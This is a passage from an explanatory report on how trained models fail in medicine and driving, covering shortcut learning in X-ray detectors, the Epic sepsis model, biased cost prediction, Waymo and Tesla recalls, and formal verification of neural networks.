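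Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. But a further experiment makes the shortcut explanation convincing. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 in the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, which made the shortcut stronger, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

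Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, partly because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards.

The first COVID-19 detectors had an even worse version of this problem, because their developers often took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and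 around Valencia in Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, had a similar drop when tested on the first dataset, and simpler models did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, pointed to the left and right markers and the position of the shoulders. To check this, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They concluded that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. The maps helped the researchers decide where to look, but the swap is stronger evidence, and an assessor can repeat it without interpreting a map.

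A test at a new hospital would have caught most of this, but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a detector can use it as a shortcut and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, because many X-rays with that diagnosis show the chest tube doctors use to treat it. A network that has learned to find tubes could do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, the patients it is meant for. A tester would have to score untreated patients separately to discover this.

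### The Epic sepsis model

The usual medical example of distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training or test data, is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records-software company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, so millions of untraceable parameters can't explain its problems.

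*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model missed 67% of these cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. An alert is most useful when a patient with sepsis has not received timely antibiotics, and the model raised alerts for such patients in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

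The table compares these results with Epic's figures and with a later study of the second version.

| | Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | Version 2, four health systems, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC found by the outside study | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60%, a level the researchers fixed |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% |

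Much of the gap for version 1 came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, and ordering them is a good sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong.

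So this example illustrates a badly chosen target at least as much as distribution shift. But there is separate evidence of a shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of version 1 gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted from any single validation study where in that range its own AUC would fall.

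Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. Version 1's AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. Comparing the versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing the two studies' results in the table, because the studies defined sepsis differently.

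Version 2 still varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of cases, staff would have to respond to scores of 14 or more at Michigan, but 37 or more at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many of those cases. Up to 30% of sepsis patients at a site met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. Staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

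By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Before switching on either version, a hospital could have run it for a few months with the scores hidden from staff, and counted only the alerts that came before a doctor had acted. This test would have exposed both the model's weak prediction target and its poor fit to that hospital.

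### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training a network usually involves randomness, for example in the starting values of some parameters, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce different networks. If many such networks do equally well on the test set but behave differently on other inputs, the training procedure is underspecified, and chance determines which network the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification in models that Google had designed for real use (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

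One was a retinal model much like the one by Krause and others described earlier. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. On 3,712 standard test images, the copies had nearly the same AUC. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from their training data, their AUCs varied more, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. Careful labelling by specialists doesn't prevent this, since all ten copies were trained on the same labels.

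D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy differed more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. Chance was unlikely to explain the extra variation for one type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but could easily explain it for another, with 437 images. They call the skin results exploratory, and the medical evidence as a whole is fairly limited.

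The results on ordinary photographs are much clearer. Fifty copies of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the originals barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

In underspecification, unlike the pneumonia shortcut, the training data don't push every copy of the model towards the same mistake. Some of the ten retinal networks may work well with the new camera, but the standard test doesn't show which ones. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour the application needs. A tester can compare results between groups of patients, use images from a new camera, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did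 with the markers.

A regulator can therefore approve a particular set of parameters but not a training procedure. If a developer trains ten copies of a model and submits the one that does best on the new camera, the final test needs fresh images from that camera, because the chosen copy may have done best partly by luck.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such software covers about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each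 patient's care would cost.

Cost was a flawed substitute for illness. Sick people generally need more care, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, while their care cost only 12% more. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

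A developer who tested the software against cost would have found little wrong with it. To see the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare its scores with health measures it did not predict, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, separately for Black and White patients. An assessor could do the same before approval if the developer had to state both the model's purpose and the quantity it predicts, and provide evidence that the two agree in each group.

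People chose cost as the target for the software to predict, so a lack of human guidance did not cause this failure. An expert who wrote rules for finding expensive patients would have produced the same bias.

### A good model in a difficult clinic

Thailand has only about 200 retinal specialists and about 4.5 million people with diabetes to screen for retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and the result can take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the model in eleven clinics and interviewed them.

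The model often gave no result because Google had, sensibly, designed it to reject poor images. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, and that those patients had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day. The software also had to send each image over the internet, which took 60 to 90 seconds according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that slow connections had limited a clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

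Accuracy figures usually leave out patients whose images the model rejects. If the model rejects a fifth of the images and half of those patients never make a second trip, the programme loses 10% of its patients, however well the model reads the remaining images. A pilot in a few ordinary clinics would have revealed this loss before approval, while a larger archive of good photographs would not have. The pilot would have needed to count every patient who arrived, not just the images the model accepted.

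The model itself performed well with patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 people at nine Thai sites, where retinal specialists also checked each image as a safety measure. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, so it measures how well the model reads images more than how well the programme reaches patients. Google says the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings.

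### Breast screening, the best evidence of success

Unlike most medical models, AI for breast screening has been tested in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in the Swedish screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

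An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard reading, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, so the early results only gave reassurance that detection had not fallen. In a later analysis, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44% with AI support.

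Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a trial with 12% fewer interval cancers when AI supported the reading. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than reading without AI, and the reduction was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove an improvement. But most of the additional cancers found were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that early detection was useful. Screening sensitivity also rose significantly.

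Results from routine use agree with the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women for further tests. The study wasn't randomised, so part of the difference could come from which examinations the radiologists read with AI. It is still valuable because it covers a much larger population than the trial, under ordinary conditions.

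MASAI tested the whole arrangement of software, radiologists and reading rules, and measured what happened to women afterwards. If the network had relied on some marker in the images, or the workflow had slowed everyone down, there is a good chance the results would have shown it. Because the trial tested this particular arrangement, it doesn't support using the software without a radiologist, or in a country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

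The results are also specific to the software version tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

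### Chatbots and models that read images and text

Language models often score very high on exam-style medical questions, but those questions leave out most of what makes a consultation difficult. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers asked them for help, the results were worse than with a Google search, because of how the volunteers worded their prompts. Exam questions list the symptoms that matter, but a worried person may leave out the important one or mention it last.

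Poor descriptions cause the same problem here that poor photographs caused at the Thai clinic. A developer can find it only by testing with people who don't know the diagnosis, and should report what those people decide to do, such as whether they call an ambulance.

Other weaknesses are easier to check. A tester can find out whether a model uses an X-ray at all by asking the same questions with the image removed. If most of the answers are still correct, the model is getting them from the wording or from how common each disease is, and its score is poor evidence that it can read X-rays. The ranking by hospital that reached an AUC of 0.861 without any images was a test of this kind.

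A tester can also reword a question without changing its meaning. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 versions to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. But the versions differed widely on questions with spelling mistakes or meaningless additions such as "and true is true". BERT is far weaker than current models, so these results don't indicate how often current models fail. They do show that models with similar average scores can perform very differently when the questions are altered.

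Models that write reports can also invent findings. A detector for a single disease can raise only one kind of false alarm, but a written report can mention any abnormality. The obvious test is to run the model on images that specialists agree are normal. If it invents no findings in 300 of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would invent findings in fewer than 1% of similar cases. This test doesn't show whether the model adds an imaginary problem when the patient has a real one, which needs a separate test set.

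### What more data or better testing would fix

More data would help most where the training set has a gap, such as a missing camera type, and it may also help models work at new hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, Zech and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.815 when trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital, although with 39 cases these differences are uncertain. But another million X-rays with the same imbalance between the two hospitals would only have reinforced the shortcut. Balancing the hospitals removed it, but that required knowing that the hospital was the problem.

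Better testing would have caught more of these failures than any other remedy, often with little effort. Separate results for each hospital were enough to reveal the pneumonia network's fault, as were a silent trial run for the sepsis model and a few weeks in ordinary clinics for the retinal model. Catching underspecification requires a stress test of every new version. All of these tests depend on people who know what might go wrong. Finding a fault also doesn't fix it, and the Thai clinics still needed better lighting, faster connections or a more tolerant model.

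To fix the software that predicted cost, someone had to decide that it should predict something else. More records would only have made it predict cost more accurately, and a larger test against cost would have confirmed this improvement.

The same problem is less obvious in sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as a case only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a model that also missed it would be scored as correct. Collecting more records of this kind, for training or testing, would not fix the error. To find those patients, doctors would have to review the notes of people whom neither the staff nor the model had flagged.

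## How data-driven driving models fail

Failures on the road are easier to find than sepsis cases that everyone missed, which may leave no sign in hospital records. Passengers and police notice many road failures, and the cars record video. Finding the cause of a failure is harder, and how hard depends largely on the design of the driving system.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular driving system divides driving between several parts. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Each part produces output that engineers can record and read. The parts may be neural networks, so a modular system can also learn most of its behaviour from data.

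An end-to-end driving model replaces these parts with one trained network. Some of these models also produce a list of objects, but the path they plan doesn't have to depend on that list.

Suppose a car runs a stop sign. With a modular system, an engineer can check whether the perception module detected the sign. If it didn't, the fault is in perception, and if it did, the fault is in a later module. With an end-to-end model, the engineer has to experiment, such as by removing the sign from the image and checking whether the planned path changes. Experiments like this, or the one that swapped the markers on X-rays, can reveal what a network responds to, but they don't identify a part that someone could repair.

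### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall over cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The first known event was on September 22, 2025, and Waymo knew of 12 citations over the following weeks. None of the events led to a collision.

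Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, which made the older feature dangerous even though it was in a different part of the system. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

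Waymo fixed the problem with a rule rather than new data. Its cars now prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had the new software by November 17. Before deciding on a recall, the company's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It went ahead with the recall, so that comparison didn't decide the outcome on its own.

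The update did not end the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and in November 2026 it opened a second into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

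At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

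The Austin district also asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. This change in operating conditions would have worked whether the software or the remote assistant was at fault.

### Traffic rules that drivers break

Six vehicles, including one Waymo, passed the stopped school bus in Austin that morning. If a developer had used recordings of the other five for imitation learning, the model would have learned to pass stopped school buses. It would learn to speed or roll through stop signs in the same way, and more recordings of the same kind would only make it repeat these violations more reliably. The developer can delete those recordings, but that is a form of curation.

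This explanation fits only some of the violations in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), an assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla has said that an end-to-end network has handled the system's city driving since 2024. When NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2025, it had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua story reposted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Neowin's *Regulators investigate Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' for traffic rule violations* also mentions cars that crossed double yellow lines or drove straight from a turn-only lane.

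Copying human drivers is a weak explanation for the worst of these cases, because people often roll through stop signs but seldom drive into oncoming traffic. The system may have misread which signal or lane applied to it. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that investigators could reproduce the fault, then alter the scene to see what changes the car's behaviour. NHTSA was still investigating in March 2026, according to Electrek, and had not announced a cause or a remedy.

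According to EVmagz, the number of reports had meanwhile risen to 80, of which 62 were complaints from drivers, 14 came from Tesla and four from the media. These figures can't be compared with Waymo's, because Waymo owns and monitors its cars, while most of the Tesla reports depend on drivers choosing to complain. Tesla drivers also correct many mistakes before anything happens.

Even after a fatal crash, the public may not learn which system was driving. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a New Jersey crash in which driver assistance was on, according to Tesla's own data. The system was either FSD or the simpler Autopilot. An assessor would need to know which, and the software version, before counting the crash as evidence about an end-to-end model.

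### Poor visibility and lost sensors

NHTSA's other large FSD investigation concerns sun glare, dust and similar conditions. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, so glare can block the system's only view of the road ahead. Tesla has added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

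In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. In other crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Late warnings are particularly serious in a driver assistance system because the driver has to take over when the system fails.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

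In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla FSD to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

The investigation is better evidence about camera-only sensing than about end-to-end learning. A modular system with only cameras would also struggle with glare, and an end-to-end model can take radar as an input. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla moved its customers' city driving to an end-to-end network.

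### Floods, roadworks and out-of-date maps

Rare scenes have caused several of Waymo's more recent recalls. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the car detected the water, slowed down and then drove into it. More pictures of floods might not have helped, since the system had already recognised the danger. Waymo first used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood, while it worked on a permanent fix.

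Roadworks have been harder to deal with. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs. These closures were planned, so Waymo could have mapped them, and its remedy included better information about planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

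Waymo restricted freeway driving and then updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

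California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the country. It filed another recall on November 19, without a permanent remedy. Nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents, but they show that the June update was not enough. They don't prove that it had no effect, because the fleet had grown and the number of freeway miles before and after the update is not public.

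### Unusual road users

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would remember that the officer was still there. A driving system needs some form of memory to do the same, which single-image tests can't detect.

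Some collisions with unusual or vulnerable road users are not failures of the model. The NTSB reported that in January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The car may have braked as soon as it could, as SMIRK did in its two simulated collisions. An assessor would still want to know whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly outside a school.

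The table compares the remedies. The vehicle numbers for Tesla are those under investigation, not recalled.

| Problem | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: traffic violations | 2.88 million | 80 reports | None announced by March 2026 | None |
| Tesla: poor visibility | 3.2 million | 9 crashes | Update to the software that detects poor visibility | Change to a warning system, outside a recall |
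| Waymo: school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations before the recall | Staying stopped takes priority | Rule |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Restrictions based on weather and maps | Operating conditions |
| Waymo: construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed | Mostly rules, with temporary limits on freeway driving |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving | Operating conditions |
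| Waymo: officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, completed November 6 | Not specified |

None of these remedies relied on new training data alone, although Waymo may have used some to improve its recognition of construction zones. Companies tend to choose rules and restrictions when they need to act quickly. Waymo, for example, restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the incident. An assessor can check such a restriction without understanding the network.

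### Why good scores on recorded driving can mislead

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to compare it with recordings of people driving. At each moment, the model receives the recorded camera images and predicts a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures the distance between that path and the one the driver took. This is called open-loop testing because the model's output never moves the car, so the next image always comes from where the human driver went.

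In closed-loop testing, the model drives a real or simulated car, so its own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a model drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. In the open-loop test, each new prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the error after one second is always 10 centimetres and the model scores very well. In the closed-loop test, if the model doesn't correct itself, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds, which is enough to take it out of its lane. The camera then shows a view that no driver in the recordings had, so the next prediction may be worse, a problem called compounding error.

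Other road users cause a similar discrepancy. If a driver in the recording merged into a gap, the gap stays open in every replay, even when the model hesitates. On a real road, the car behind might close it.

Open-loop scores also give little weight to the moments that matter most. In a ten-minute recording, a driver might spend ten seconds braking for a stop sign. A model that ignores the sign but otherwise matches the driver is wrong for less than 2% of the recording. Many models receive the car's recent speed or positions as input. Such a model can learn to keep braking because the car is already slowing down, without learning to look for the sign. It does well on the recording, where the human driver starts the braking, but may never start braking by itself. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

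Closed-loop testing has its own weakness, because a simulator needs other drivers who react plausibly as well as realistic images.

### Tests on altered scenes

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how publicly available end-to-end models handle dangers missing from ordinary recordings. They made three-dimensional reconstructions of 140 recorded street scenes and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian hidden behind it. The pedestrian stepped out when the car was between 1.1 and 2 seconds from a collision. Each of the 200 test scenes was paired with one that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian, to detect models that always brake. In a second set of tests, the models had to stop at inserted stop signs.

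The main results are open-loop, but they are more informative than the usual measure, distance from a human driver's path, because the researchers checked whether the model's planned path would hit the pedestrian and whether it would stop before the line. They then trained the models further on new scenes of the same kind, with more of the types where a model still failed. A rule-based program supplied the correct driving. The table shows results for two of the models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which combine a language model with driving.

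| | AutoVLA, before | AutoVLA, after | ReCogDrive, before | ReCogDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the hidden pedestrian | 26% | 58% | 39% | 77% |
| Stopped before the line | 10% | 90% | 0% | 67% |

The original models did very badly on both tasks, perhaps partly because the inserted figures looked artificial. Some of the improvement after retraining may come from the models getting used to such images. A closed-loop test with a real car provides some evidence that retraining did more than this. The original ReCogDrive passed the hidden pedestrian safely in one of five runs, and the retrained version in four of five. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 10% of the time. Luo and colleagues also report improvements in closed-loop simulation.

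The retrained models improved mostly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle, and their braking after the pedestrian appeared remained limited. Slowing down near a blocked view is good driving, but an assessor who read only the collision-free rate might conclude that the models had become much better at reacting to pedestrians.

The training needed to include scenes without a pedestrian. When the researchers left them out, the collision-free rate rose to 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. A regulator who set a target for avoiding pedestrians but none for needless braking would have preferred this version of the model.

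Tests on ordinary recorded driving would probably have shown little of the improvement. At each stage, the researchers kept only versions whose error on those recordings was at most 10% above the original model's, so a retrained model could score slightly worse than the original while hitting far fewer pedestrians.

Learning one task also made the next one harder to learn. When the researchers taught the models about hidden pedestrians and then stop signs, AutoVLA stopped before the line in 60% of cases instead of 90%, and ReCogDrive in 36% instead of 67%. A developer who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore can't assume that the next fix will work as well.

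### Failures that modular systems share

Rare scenes, out-of-date maps and poor visibility are problems for modular driving systems too. Waymo's system is at least partly modular, since its recall reports describe prediction, recognition and the weighing of hazards as distinct functions, and it has had trouble with school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. Autoware's planner, which crashed often in simulation, is also part of a modular system, as was the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

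An end-to-end driving model trained only on data can learn traffic rules only from the behaviour of recorded drivers, including their violations. A modular planner can contain a written rule about stop signs, even if its perception network learned from data.

The designs also differ in how engineers repair them. Waymo traced the school-bus fault to an interaction between two functions and changed a priority within weeks. Luo and colleagues had no such priority to change, so they used five rounds of training with 2,100 hidden-pedestrian scenes and as many without a pedestrian. The better of the two models in the table still failed in almost a quarter of the tests. But the modular design did not keep Waymo's fault out of the August release, and most of the school-bus incidents came after the repair. A modular design helps an assessor find out what went wrong, but the repaired system still needs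 testing as a whole.

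## What can be proved about a trained network, and what monitors can catch

Testing checks a network only on the inputs somebody collected, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has ever seen. The property to be proved is always that the network maps every input in a set P to an output in a set Q. For example, P might contain every nearby position and speed of another aircraft, and Q every output that tells the pilot to turn. A verification tool, or solver, either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

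### How a solver proves a property

Most networks that solvers handle consist largely of simple units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so the unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, only linear arithmetic is left, which computers do easily. The difficulty is that n units have up to 2^n combinations of states.

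Suppose we want to prove that the output of a tiny network never exceeds 1. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The crudest method calculates the range of each unit separately and adds the ranges. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so this method only shows that the output lies between 0 and 2. The bound is too loose because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never both positive.

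Splitting into cases solves this. If x is positive, the second unit is off and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 either way, so the property holds.

A solver can also bound each unit with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so this method proves the property without splitting any units. The leading solvers combine the two methods by carrying straight-line bounds through all the layers and splitting a unit only when the bounds are too loose. Each split tightens the bounds elsewhere, and many other units often no longer need to be split.

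### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input. It scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

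In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver for these networks. In principle it had to check 2^300 cases per network, but after it had split about a tenth of the units into cases, the bounds often settled the rest. The solver took more than five hours to prove that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Proving another property for 41 networks took 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

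Solvers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The table shows some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

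| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a region of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers, one of them for medical queries | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
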